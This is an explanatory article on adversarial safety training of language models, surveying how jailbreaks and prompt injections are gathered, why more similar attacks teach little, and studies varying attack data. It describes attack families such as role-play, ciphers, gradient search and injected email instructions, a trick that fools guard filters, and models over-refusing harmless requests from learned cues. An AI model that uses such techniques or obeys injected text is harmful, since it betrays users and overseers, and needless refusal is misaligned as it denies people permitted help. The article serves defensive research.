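# Diminishing returns of adversarial training data and the role of human red-teamers in finding new attacks

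## How are language models trained to resist attacks, and where do the attacks come from?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, receive safety training before release. Developers train them to refuse requests for help with things like weapons or fraud, and to follow instructions from the person or company using them rather than instructions in text from strangers. Some people then look for attacks, which are inputs that get around this training. Developers usually respond with adversarial training, in which they collect attacks and train the model on them so that it learns to resist. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international group of experts, almost all state-of-the-art models go through adversarial training.

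The attacks come from red-teaming, the practice of deliberately attacking a system to find its failures. People did most of this work by hand until about 2022. Since then, developers have increasingly used software, which can generate hundreds of thousands of attacks. Training on more attacks of a familiar kind eventually adds little safety, and a single attack of a new kind can still succeed. How much the search for new kinds of attack depends on people has changed from year to year.

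### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and attack families

A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse. A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions it should ignore. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies a prompt injection as direct when the user types it, for example to make an airline's booking assistant break its rule of discussing only flights. It is indirect when a third party hides it in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email. The victim is then often the user, who might ask for a summary of their email without knowing that one message contains an instruction to forward private files. NIST attributes the weakness to models receiving instructions and data through the same channel, with no technical marker to show that the email is only data.

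The defended model is the language model being trained or tested, together with any filters around it. Researchers score attacks on it by the attack success rate (ASR), a term used for two different measures. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the share of attempts that an evaluator judges successful. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), a paper about OpenAI's automated attacker, uses the share of test scenarios in which at least one attack works. This second rate rises as the attacker makes more attempts. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* found, from developers' own figures, that an attacker with ten tries at a prompt injection still succeeded about half the time. If the tries were independent, a success rate of only 7% per try would produce that result.

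The measured ASR also depends on the evaluator. Wan and colleagues ran eight automated evaluators on the same 520 responses from one Llama 3 model, and the ASR per attempt ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. A human reader found 5.0%. Figures from different studies are therefore hard to compare, even when they are all called ASR per attempt.

An attack family is a group of attacks that work by the same underlying idea, however differently they are worded. Suppose a cooking assistant has been told to keep a soup recipe secret. One user asks it to play a grandmother who recites the recipe as a bedtime story. Another asks for a scene from a play in which a head chef dictates the recipe to an apprentice. The requests share few words, but both hide the recipe inside a fiction, and a model that could detect this trick would resist both. A request for the recipe in Morse code belongs to a different family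 because it relies on encoding the recipe.

NIST groups role-play with attacks that set a model's tendency to follow instructions against its safety training. It groups codes, ciphers and rare languages with attacks that the model can interpret but that its safety training did not cover. The boundaries between families of attacks are partly a matter of judgement, which will complicate counting the families.

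### What developers do with an attack once they have it

The most direct way to train on attacks is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer pairs each attack with a safe answer and trains the model to reproduce that answer. Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes this procedure for Gemini 2.5. The team wrote a large and varied set of realistic conversations in which the model uses tools such as email. They then used automated search to find injected texts that made the model leak private data, and another program to generate many thousands more from those texts. To get a safe answer for each successful attack, they added a warning to the model's instructions and kept only the replies that ignored the injection and did what the user had asked.

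In reinforcement learning, the defended model responds to an attack, a grader scores the response, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Wallace and colleagues note that fine-tuning needs fully labelled demonstrations, whereas reinforcement learning needs only the malicious prompts and a way to reward proper behaviour. For prompt injections, the reward can also depend on whether the model finished the user's original task, so that it is not rewarded for stopping work whenever a text looks odd. The Gemini team combined fine-tuning with reinforcement learning.

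Developers can also use attacks to train a separate filter, without changing the language model's own weights. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this at Anthropic in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They started with written rules about which content to permit and which to block. A model without refusal training wrote questions and answers of both kinds, and software then translated and paraphrased them or wrapped them in jailbreak techniques. The team also gave a model descriptions of known techniques and had it write new attacks. They added harmless queries to the training data to limit over-refusal (refusing harmless requests). One filter reads the user's input, and the other reads the answer as it appears and can cut it off midway. The filtered system refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts kept out of training, compared with 14% without filters. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary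 traffic and needed about 24% more computation.

When the attacks come from a list drawn up beforehand, all of this amounts to roughly the same optimisation problem. For supervised fine-tuning one can write it as

$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta;\, a_i, s_i)\;+\;\lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \ell(\theta;\, u_j, r_j)$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The fixed attack set contains $n$ attacks, and $s_i$ is the safe answer to attack $a_i$. The loss $\ell$ measures how far the model is from giving the desired answer, and is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to that answer. The second sum adds up the loss on $m$ ordinary tasks $u_j$ with good answers $r_j$, and $\lambda$ sets how much those tasks count. Without the second sum, a model could achieve a low loss by refusing everything.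 For a filter, the answer is a label, harmful or harmless. For reinforcement learning, the negative of the reward replaces the loss.

Training minimizes the model's average loss over a list of attacks. That average leaves out any attack that nobody added to the list, and the list stays the same as the model changes.

### From paid crowds to attacking models

Some attacks come from experts employed by developers or outside organizations. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper on a later version of Anthropic's filters, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) thank red-teamers recruited through the security company HackerOne, the British and American government AI institutes, and the non-profit FAR.AI. Other attacks come from paid crowds, public contests and users who attack a product after its release.

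Anthropic ran the first very large crowdsourced collection of attacks on language models (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*). The team had 324 American crowdworkers hold open-ended conversations with an AI assistant and try to make it behave badly. After each turn, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. The team used those choices to train a preference model, a program that scores replies for harmlessness, and used the scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. Among assistants trained this way, which ranged from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters, larger ones were harder to attack, while plain language models showed no such trend.

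The collection contained 38,961 attacks, several times more than any similar set then available. Most of the workers earned only $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations, or $1.50 to $1.90 an attack. About 50 of them produced some 80% of the attacks, so the variety of the set depended on the imagination of a fairly small group.

A few months before that paper appeared, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) showed how to generate test cases without human writers. The researchers, at DeepMind, argued that human annotation is too expensive to produce many diverse test cases. In their method, one language model writes questions, the target model answers them, and a classifier picks out the harmful answers. Using a one-line prompt, they generated half a million questions, of which 18,444 (3.7%) drew an offensive reply.

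The process still relied partly on people, because the classifier had learned what counts as offensive from an earlier set of human attacks on chatbots. In that set, 36% of the questions were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% of the machine-written ones, and Perez and colleagues concluded that the two approaches concentrate on different failures. When they then trained the question-writer by reinforcement learning, its success rate per question passed 40%, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". This is an early case of narrowing, in which a trained attacker's output loses variety while its success rate holds or rises.

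Automated attacks have since multiplied, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a steady move from manual engineering to automated search. The simplest method is to prompt an ordinary model to write attacks. Search algorithms instead alter a text repeatedly and keep the changes that bring it closer to success. Some use the target's internal gradients, which requires access to its weights, while others have an attacking model revise its text after each of the target's replies. Developers can also train the attacking model, so that its own weights change as it learns which attacks work. OpenAI's GPT-Red is the largest documented example of a trained attacker.

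Cost explains much of this move. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) considered expert humans the best source of attacks tailored to a particular defence, but still saw a need for automation because large-scale human testing is expensive. By 2025 Anthropic was offering up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked across a whole set of forbidden questions. This was much harder than anything asked of the 2022 crowd, so the two prices are not directly comparable, but they do suggest that useful human work costs more as models improve. Automated search can also require a lot of computation. Nasr and colleagues report that one well-known gradient method takes 500 steps of 512 queries each to optimise a single short string. Once someone has a working attack, though, a language model can cheaply produce a thousand more like it.

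### Plentiful attacks, and models that still fall

This training has helped, but attacks still succeed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a joint statement of research aims, says developers have made their safeguards much harder to break. It also calls adversarial training "a standard but flawed defense" and cites a contest that found more than 60,000 exploits against 19 production systems. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) ran automated attacks on three heavily safety-trained models and counted only harmful answers that at least four of five AI judges confirmed. It obtained 1,315 from Opus 4.8, 620 from Fable 5 and 1,282 from Fable 5.1, which faced only half as many attack families.

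Testing a model only on familiar attacks can overstate its resistance, as the Gemini results show. A collection of 1,799 prompts with injections tuned against Gemini 2.0 had an ASR of 92% on that model but only 18% on the adversarially trained Gemini 2.5. The team then ran an adaptive attack, meaning one designed or tuned against the particular defence it faces, by using one of its search methods against Gemini 2.5. This attack succeeded 94.6% of the time in a scenario involving a calendar tool that the training had not covered, and 53.6% of the time with the email tool, which it had. The team had used the same search method to help write the training data, so even a known method could beat the model by finding new attacks. Nasr and colleagues found a wider gap in Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions. Ready-made attacks from a standard benchmark had an ASR of 2%,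 while a search attack in the same setting had an ASR of 96%.

Training a model on some attacks can also help it resist others it has never seen. In *Antares-Smaug* (2026), training on four attack families cut the success rate of several similar but unseen attacks, which also worked by planting a sentence in the text, from 33.4% to 3.4%. The same training cut the success rate of another unseen group, which relied on unusual Unicode characters and on flooding the input, only from 25.4% to 20.2%. Developers can now generate attacks cheaply and in any number, but the models they train on them are still vulnerable to unfamiliar ones.

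## Why does another similar attack teach a model so little?

Adversarial training adjusts a model's weights slightly after each batch of attacks. A new attack is useful only if it changes those adjustments, and an attack that resembles thousands of others in the training set often changes them very little.

### Attacks the model already resists

In supervised fine-tuning, the loss on an attack is 2.3 when the model gives the safe answer a probability of 10%, but only 0.01 when that probability is 99%. The gradient, which sets the direction and size of the weight update, also shrinks. If we treat the safe answer as a single choice, the gradient at the model's output is proportional to one minus that probability, so it is 90 times smaller in the second case.

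In reinforcement learning the signal can disappear altogether. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, trained an attacking model and a defended model with a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each harmful goal, the attacking model makes several separate attempts, and the defended model answers each of them. These answers form a group. A grader gives answer $g$ a reward $r_g$, and training compares that reward with the rest of the group:

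$$A_g=\frac{r_g-\mu}{\sigma+\epsilon}$$

Here $A_g$ is the advantage, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

With a fixed attack set, the group consists of several answers to the same attack. Suppose the model answers one attack eight times, and the grader gives 1 for a safe answer and 0 for a harmful one. With seven safe answers and one harmful one, the mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The harmful answer gets an advantage of about −2.6 and each safe answer about +0.4, so training pushes the model strongly away from the harmful answer. If all eight answers are safe, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the group contributes no gradient,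 as Bullwinkel and colleagues note. The same is true when all eight answers are harmful, so the model also learns nothing from an attack that always works.

If a model answers an attack safely 99% of the time, only about 8% of groups of eight answers will contain both safe and unsafe ones. At 99.9% the figure is 0.8%, and nearly all the computation used on that attack is wasted. A developer can get some training signal by sampling more answers. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty, 2026) points out that safety training usually makes unsafe answers rare without eliminating them. If each answer has a 0.1% chance of being unsafe, a thousand answers have a 63% chance of including at least one unsafe answer. The others will mostly be repeated refusals, which add little to training.

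With graded rewards, small differences between safe answers can produce advantages as large as those from a real failure. If a grader scores eight safe answers between 0.97 and 0.99, the formula divides these small differences by an equally small spread. The differences may reflect only noise in the grading.

*DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the signal faded during the safety training of a reasoning model. After about 100 steps, the reward levelled off near its maximum of 1.0, and the size of the policy-gradient loss, the part of the training objective that carries the reward signal, fell sharply.

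### Attacks that carry the same information

An attack that still works does produce a gradient, but a second attack built the same way will produce a similar one. Statisticians measure this kind of overlap with the effective sample size, the number of independent examples that would be as informative as the correlated examples one actually has:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

Here, $r$ is the correlation between any two attacks' contributions to the training update. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are interchangeable. The formula comes from the variance of an average. The average of $n$ independent quantities, each with variance $s^2$, has variance $s^2/n$. If every pair has correlation $r$, the variance is $1+(n-1)r$ times as large, so the average is as noisy as an average of fewer independent quantities.

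With 10,000 attacks and a correlation of 0.1, the denominator is 1,000.9 and the effective sample size is about 10. The first ten attacks are worth 5.3 independent examples and the first hundred are worth 9.2, so the other 9,900 add only 0.8. Adding more attacks can't raise the effective sample size above $1/r$, which is 10.

The correlation of 0.1 is only an illustration, and in real attack sets the correlation varies from pair to pair. Attacks from the same family should overlap much more than attacks from different families. If the same 10,000 attacks came from ten unrelated families of 1,000, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, they would be worth about 99 independent examples.

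*Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) derives a similar limit for general training text. When a developer samples repeatedly from a pool of $K$ distinct documents, the number of independent directions in which the data can push the model levels off at $K/\rho$, where $\rho$ reflects how much the documents overlap in meaning. This limit shrinks with scale, so rewording an example should help less in large training runs than in small ones.

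Machine-written data can be very repetitive. *How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?* (2026) measured repetition in the output of a system that extracts information from medical records. Only 10.9% of the tokens, the word fragments that language models process, carried information found nowhere else in the corpus, and 79.4% were redundant. The redundancy arose because the system copied the same source narrative into many records, so these percentages do not apply to attacks. But tools that turn one seed attack, usually found by a person, into thousands of variants also produce a lot of text from very little material.

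### Families the generator never produces

Repetition would matter less if a generator eventually produced every kind of attack. A simple coverage model shows what happens when it does not. Suppose there are 20 attack families, each accounting for 5% of real attacks. A developer's generator puts 91% of its output into one family and 1% into each of nine others, and never produces the remaining ten. Suppose also that a single example teaches the defended model to resist a whole family.

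If family $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of the generator's output, the chance that it is missing from $n$ generated attacks is $(1-p_i)^n$. Weighting each family by $q_i$, its share of real attacks, gives the expected share of real attacks that training has not covered:

$$U(n)=\sum_i q_i(1-p_i)^n$$

$U$ is about 91% after 10 generated attacks, 66% after 100, and 50% after both 1,000 and 100,000. The first few attacks almost always include the dominant family, but learning it lowers $U$ by only five percentage points. The nine rare families each appear on average once per hundred attacks. By 1,000 attacks, all nine have almost certainly appeared in training, so more attacks from the generator don't lower $U$ further. One attack from each of the ten missing families would remove the remaining 50%.

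*Scale Dependent Data Duplication* also measures variety as 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. By this measure, the generator's ten families are equivalent to only 1.2 equally common ones.

The sum comes from *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021), which studies a learner that only memorises. The learner answers correctly on items it has seen before and fails on all others. Hutter assumed that training and test items come from the same source, so $p_i$ and $q_i$ are equal. If a few items are common and a long tail of others is rare, with frequency proportional to $i^{-3/2}$ for the $i$-th most common item, the error falls as $n^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as much data. Returns therefore diminish steeply even with a perfectly representative generator, although more data keeps reducing the error.

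The error does stop falling if the generator leaves out the tail. *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) extends Hutter's model to training data from an AI system that produces only the $k$ most common items. With the same frequencies, the error stops falling after roughly $k^{3/2}$ samples. For 100 items this is about 1,000 samples, ignoring constant factors. If even a small fraction $\pi$ of the training data comes from the real source, the error eventually starts to fall again, after roughly $k^{3/2}/\pi$ samples. With 1% real data that is 100,000 samples, of which about 1,000 are real. Dohmatob and colleagues found that this effect is weaker when the right answer is partly random. Their theory is about synthetic data in general, but it suggests that a small, steady supply of attacks from outside the generator could help more than its size implies.

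Several assumptions in the 20-family example are idealised:

- Families are separate, and learning one does not help with another. In the *Antares-Smaug* experiment resistance did carry over to similar attacks, so the example is too pessimistic about families that are close relatives.
- One example teaches a whole family permanently. This is too optimistic. Gemini 2.5 still fell to a search method that had helped to write its own training data.
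- Real attackers use all families equally and do not react to the defence. An attacker who notices that ten families still work will use those ten, and will then succeed far more than half the time.
- The generator's habits are fixed. A learning attacker changes its habits during training, though it can also lose variety.

### Learning the wrong feature

Even when the generator covers a family of attacks, the model may learn a surface cue instead of the family's underlying idea. Suppose every role-play attack in the training set for the cooking assistant with the secret soup recipe mentions a grandmother. The model can reach a very low loss by refusing any request that mentions one. It would then still give the recipe to a user who asks for it as a scene from a play, and it would refuse someone who innocently asks what to cook for their grandmother. More grandmother attacks would not correct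 this, because they all contain the cue the model already uses to refuse.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, found such cues in models fine-tuned to resist prompt injection. In the training data for these defences, the injected instruction often comes late in the prompt. The researchers put two harmless general-knowledge questions in one prompt and recorded which ones the models refused. An undefended Llama 3 model refused the second question 4% of the time. After fine-tuning with the StruQ defence, it refused the first question 6% of the time and the second 90% of the time. After fine-tuning with SecAlign, another defence, it refused the second 34% of the time. Adding a single word common in attacks also increased false refusals, by up to 50%, while comparable technical words did not.

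These mistakes were all on harmless text, but cues can also make a filter miss harmful text. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) studied guard models, which are filters that label a model's answers as harmful or harmless. WildGuardMix, a widely used training set, contains 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labeled harmless. A guard trained on this set could learn to treat the wording of a refusal as a sign of safety. The team added a stock refusal sentence to the start of 282 harmful answers. For 37.7% of the answers, at least one of three such sentences changed WildGuard's verdict from harmful to harmless. WildGuard had originally caught only 67% of the answers, so it lost more than half of its correct detections. Three neutral sentences changed the verdict for only 0.7%.

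The refusal sentences had much less effect on two guards trained on Aegis2 or data derived from it, which includes a wider range of safe answers. They changed those guards' verdicts for 5.6% and 4.9% of the answers, close to the rates for neutral sentences. The guards differ in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that the data made the difference, but it fits the explanation. Another 10,000 refusals with the same label would only have made the misleading cue look more reliable.

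A training run traced by Liu and colleagues suggests how cue learning and the vanishing signal combine. During the first 40 steps the reward rose quickly, but the model became more dependent on the standard formatting around a chat message and resisted harmful requests less well without it. Over the next 60 steps this dependence weakened while over-refusal kept rising, which the researchers interpret as a shift towards relying on sensitive keywords. By then the reward was near its maximum, even though the model did not reliably judge what the user intended, so little training signal remained to correct it.

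This reading of the curves is partly conjecture, but the team tested a remedy. They added harmless requests containing the same sensitive words and trained the model to make the same decisions with the formatting masked. Over-refusal fell by more than 58%, and the loss of safety from removing the formatting shrank by up to 72%.

Surface cues can also reveal which dataset an attack comes from. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, used 18 datasets to train simple classifiers to separate attacks from harmless prompts based on the internal activations of language models. In a standard test, where the training and test examples came from the same datasets, one classifier had an AUC of 0.996, meaning that it would rank a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless prompt 99.6% of the time. When Fomin held out each dataset in turn, the classifier's AUC fell to 0.912. Some of this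 drop may come from unfamiliar attacks in the held-out datasets, but another classifier could tell which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. Since many of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless prompts, recognising the dataset is often enough to get the label right.

A cue that predicts the label in a dataset may not influence every model. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, studied records from the prompt-injection benchmark AgentDojo, where a particular tag surrounds the injected text. The tag appeared in all 352 unsafe steps but in only 321 of the 868 safe ones. They prompted models to act as guards and reworded the tag. Claude Haiku 4.5 then blocked 8.3 percentage points fewer steps, while GPT-5.6 Luna's blocking rate did not change. Replacing tool names with meaningless ones changed Haiku's blocking rate by 11.5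 points and Luna's by 1. Haiku still blocked every unsafe step, so the changes affected only its false alarms. A suspicious pattern in the data is therefore only a reason to test whether each model relies on it.

### A comparison with software fuzzing

Software testers met a version of this problem earlier. Fuzzing means running a program on enormous numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, analysed more than four years of processor time spent fuzzing almost 300 open-source programs. Doubling the number of machines halved the time needed to find the same bugs. But finding each additional vulnerability in the same time required an exponential increase in machines, often roughly a doubling.

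In one of their hypothetical examples, Google runs its fuzzers on 2.5 million machines for a month, then finds and fixes five critical bugs. An attacker who runs the same setup on 5 million machines for a month would have at most about a 15% chance of finding another.

Their explanation uses nearly the same sum as the coverage model. If a random input has probability $p_i$ of triggering bug $i$, the expected number of bugs found after $n$ inputs is $\sum_i [1-(1-p_i)^n]$. Common bugs appear quickly and then keep reappearing. If the remaining bugs' probabilities are spread over many orders of magnitude, each doubling of $n$ adds only a few bugs to the expected total.

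The comparison with attack generation holds best when a developer keeps sampling from an unchanging generator. It may also hold for generators that use some feedback. The fuzzers in the study keep any input that reaches new parts of the program and build on it, but the computation they needed still grew exponentially.

The comparison with fuzzing is weaker when the attacker learns, because Böhme and Falk's result assumes the same fuzzer throughout. Wallace and colleagues saw simple attacks early in GPT-Red's training, while more complex ones, such as text that imitates the defended model's own reasoning, emerged only later. The probability of producing a given family of attacks had changed, which Böhme and Falk's formula does not allow for. Also, fixing a bug in a program usually removes only that bug, whereas adversarial training can protect against related attacks and can also fail to stop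 the attack it targeted.

Changing who or what searches for attacks may help more than adding machines. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) models the rate of discovering software vulnerabilities as a power law with exponent $\alpha$, where a larger $\alpha$ means the rate falls faster. In the experiments it draws on, $\alpha$ was between 2 and 4 for a simple fuzzer and about 0.4 for the people in a bug bounty programme as a group. If the decline is measured over time, each doubling of the time spent cuts the fuzzer's discovery rate to between a quarter and a sixteenth of its previous value, and the group's to about three quarters. One plausible reason is that people in a group use different methods and so have different blind spots. These figures concern software and predate current AI models, so we can't tell from them how people compare with automated attackers on language models.

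### A plateau, or a test that has run out of room

Any of these mechanisms can make a model's measured resistance stop improving. It can also stop improving because the model already resists nearly every attack in the test. In that case the plateau reflects the limits of the benchmark, and doesn't show how well the model resists other attacks or whether that resistance is still improving.

If the developer in the 20-family example tests the model on fresh attacks from the same generator, the expected ASR per attempt is about 8% after 10 training attacks, 3% after 100 and practically zero after 1,000. The developer sees a nearly perfect score even though real attackers still succeed half the time. A model that had also learned the ten missing families would get the same score on that test.

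Small tests stop detecting improvement sooner than large ones. If 2 of 200 attacks succeed, the measured rate is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 3.6%, so further training could halve the true rate without the test detecting it. Averages can also hide differences. Fomin found that the gap in accuracy between the two kinds of test ranged from 1 to 25 percentage points across individual datasets, and that datasets on which the classifier was almost perfect under either kind pulled down the average gap.

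A score can also level off below 100% because of problems with the test. Wallace and colleagues note that wrong labels, ambiguous cases and errors in the reward sometimes prevent any model from getting a perfect score on their tests. If a model stays at 97%, the missing three percentage points may come from remaining weaknesses in the model or from mistakes in the test.

Harder and less familiar tests help tell these cases apart. For GPT-5.6, released in 2026, Wallace and colleagues ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they succeeded, then trained the model on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept some datasets, and the whole area of agentic coding, out of training. Resistance on these held-out tests rose above 50% during training and reached 89% on one of them, so the model was still learning something that carried over to attacks it had not trained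 on. But GPT-Red wrote both halves of the ranked set, so any family of attacks it never produces would be missing from both. The team therefore also tested GPT-5.6 on attacks that people had written for a 2025 contest.

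## What happens when the amount or the variety of attack data is changed?

If extra attacks stop helping because they repeat what a model has already learned, a varied training set should protect a model better than a repetitive set of the same size. Adding attacks should also keep helping as long as they teach the model something new. Ordinary collections of attacks are a poor test of either prediction because larger collections tend to be more varied. A few experiments have changed the variety while keeping the amount fixed, and others have come close to changing only the amount.

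### The same number of attacks, more or less varied

Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025) came closest to a clean test in *TRIDENT*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on harmful requests paired with safe answers. In separate experiments, they varied the wording of the requests, the kinds of harm involved, and the jailbreak tactics that disguised them. They measured attack success rate (ASR) per attempt, counting only answers that the judge, GPT-4o mini, gave the worst of five harm scores.

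To test the effect of varied wording, the researchers compared a varied set of 3,000 requests with two repetitive sets of the same size. They made one repetitive set by having a model rewrite requests in simpler vocabulary, and the other by selecting requests that closely resembled one another. Averaged over seven test sets, the attack success rate was 27% before training, 19% after training on either repetitive set and 12% after training on the varied one. On HarmBench, a widely used list of harmful requests, training on the repetitive sets made essentially no difference.

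The team trained one model on two of 14 harm categories and another on all 14, using requests of similar length. The model trained on two categories did somewhat better on those two and worse on the rest.

The experiment on tactics is the most relevant to attack families. Wu and colleagues made three training sets from the same sample of harmful requests. The first put every request in the past tense. The second used ReNeLLM, which rewrites each request and nests it in a task such as completing a table or a program. The third mixed six tactics: these two plus ciphers, code, rare languages and invented personas. The table gives the measured ASR per attempt.

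| Test set | Before training | Past tense only | ReNeLLM only | Six tactics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 19% | 8% | 7% | 2% |
| XSTest, put in the past tense | 41% | 12% | 20% | 3% |
| AdvBench, with personas | 44% | 49% | 36% | 9% |
| SC-Safety, in Chinese | 35% | 23% | 8% | 8% |
| StrongREJECT | 25% | 17% | 18% | 9% |
| DAN | 49% | 30% | 26% | 20% |
| JailbreakV | 45% | 28% | 24% | 19% |
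| Average | 37% | 24% | 20% | 10% |

The most surprising result came from the past-tense test, where the model trained only on past-tense attacks failed 12% of the time and the model trained on the mixture failed 3% of the time, even though the past tense was only one of the mixture's six tactics. Variety seems to have helped even against a tactic that the narrow set covered far more heavily. The persona result is less impressive, because only the mixture, of the three training sets, contained persona attacks. On DAN and JailbreakV, two outside collections of jailbreaks, the model trained on the mixture beat the one trained on ReNeLLM alone by only five or six percentage points.

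The mixture may also have been harder than the single-tactic sets. Its disguised requests had all got past Llama 3.1 8B, and the single-tactic sets may not have been filtered the same way. Some of the mixture's advantage could therefore come from difficulty rather than variety.

Wu and colleagues also compared their mixture with six existing datasets, taking 3,000 examples from each. One was a crowdsourced set that Ganguli and colleagues had collected at Anthropic. Training on it cut the ASR on HarmBench from 19% to 7%, but on AdvBench with personas the ASR rose from 44% to 46%. This comparison is less controlled than the experiment on tactics, because the crowdsourced set came with its own answers, whereas Wu's team wrote new safe answers for four of the other sets. The quality of the answers could therefore explain part of the gap. On StrongREJECT, two of the older datasets did slightly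 better than the mixture.

*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) applied the same idea to attacks that are not text, training models while pushing their internal activations in directions that make refusal less likely. A small but diverse set of directions kept the benefit of the full set, while using a single direction in each round left the model considerably more vulnerable. Training on refusals with no attacks gave the lowest loss and the fastest convergence but also the weakest resistance, so a low training loss is a poor sign that a model can withstand attack.

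People can also supply the variety. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) studied this on a reading task unrelated to safety, in which a model decides whether a sentence follows from a paragraph. Crowdworkers wrote 550 examples a round for 20 rounds. Some wrote without seeing a model, some tried to fool a fixed model, and some tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. By the end, the examples aimed at the retrained model were less similar to one another than those written without a model, and training on them led to 26% fewer errors on a test written by experts.

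This advantage took time to appear. Over the first four rounds, the examples written without a model were the most useful, and examples aimed at the retrained model cost about twice as much each. Fresh, varied examples from people raised the level at which training stalled, but accuracy on the team's validation data still began to level off around round 20. At that point, the best model got 84.4% of the expert test right, compared with 93.2% for people. None of the three collections improved accuracy on two outside test sets.

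### More attacks from the same source

When all the attacks come from the same source, much of the training set can be unnecessary. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) tested this on OLMoE and a Qwen model, which pass each piece of text through only a few of their sub-networks. In most settings, training on 25% to 50% of the available jailbreaks protected the models about as well as training on all of them. The results were less consistent for some of the stronger attacks, such as those that use persuasion.

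Very small sets of attack data behave differently. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well a developer could block a new jailbreak after seeing one example of it. They used six attack strategies, including ciphers, conversations that drift towards a forbidden topic, and prompts packed with examples of a model complying. For each strategy, a language model summarised how it worked and wrote up to 1,000 imitations aimed at other harmful requests. The team then fine-tuned an input filter on the imitations and ordinary queries, and used it to protect GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

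The average attack success rate (ASR) per attempt was 12% with the original examples alone and about 1.3% with 1,000 imitations per strategy. When the team used fewer imitations, it repeated the data until the training set reached the same size, so the gain came from new text and not from longer training. A likely explanation is that a filter trained on one example can learn that example's topic or phrasing, whereas a thousand imitations on different topics have little in common except the trick. Using the strongest model instead of the weakest to write the imitations cut the ASR by about 40%, a smaller effect than that of increasing their number.

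This is good evidence that more attack data helps within a family of attacks, at least up to a thousand attacks. The ASR also fell more than 15-fold on altered versions of the six strategies, such as ones that used Morse code in place of another cipher, compared with more than 240-fold on the unaltered versions. But the filter had been given an example of every strategy in the test, so the result doesn't show whether it would block a new one.

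*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, reported gains over a much larger range. The researchers extracted 105,000 uses of jailbreak tactics from real conversations with chatbots and grouped them into about 5,700 clusters. They then had language models disguise harmful requests with two to seven of these tactics at a time. Their dataset, WildJailbreak, contains 262,000 prompts, including direct requests and harmless prompts, each paired with an answer.

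To measure the effect of size, the researchers mixed increasing amounts of WildJailbreak with 150,000 ordinary training examples. Just 2,000 safety items produced a large improvement, but it took up to 60,000 to get more than 95% satisfactory responses, counting both refusals of harmful prompts and answers to harmless ones. More data kept helping well beyond the first few thousand items, although the last part of the improvement took up to thirty times as much data as the first.

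Variety grew along with amount across these 60,000 items, because each addition brought new combinations from thousands of tactics. That may be why the protection carried over to attacks from other sources. Attempts from the DAN collection succeeded 14% of the time against a model trained on a 200,000-item sample of WildJailbreak, compared with 66% against a model trained only on the ordinary data.

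*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) presents the most serious challenge to the idea of a plateau. The team trained language models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters as classifiers, for example to recognise spam. They attacked the models with GCG, which uses a model's gradients to search for a short string that changes its answer. In each round, they added 200 new attacks to a pool and trained on a mixture of attacked and clean examples.

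After five rounds of adversarial training, which used only 1,000 attacks in total, the attack success rate on several tasks had fallen from above 90% to below 20%. This rate is the share of correctly classified texts that the search could alter to make the model misclassify them. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. All the attacks came from one method, so more examples from a single family evidently still helped after the first few hundred.

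However, GCG optimised each new batch in this pool against the current model, so the additions targeted its remaining weaknesses. The experiment supports adding more attacks when they are updated as the model changes, but it doesn't show that a larger fixed set would have had the same effect.

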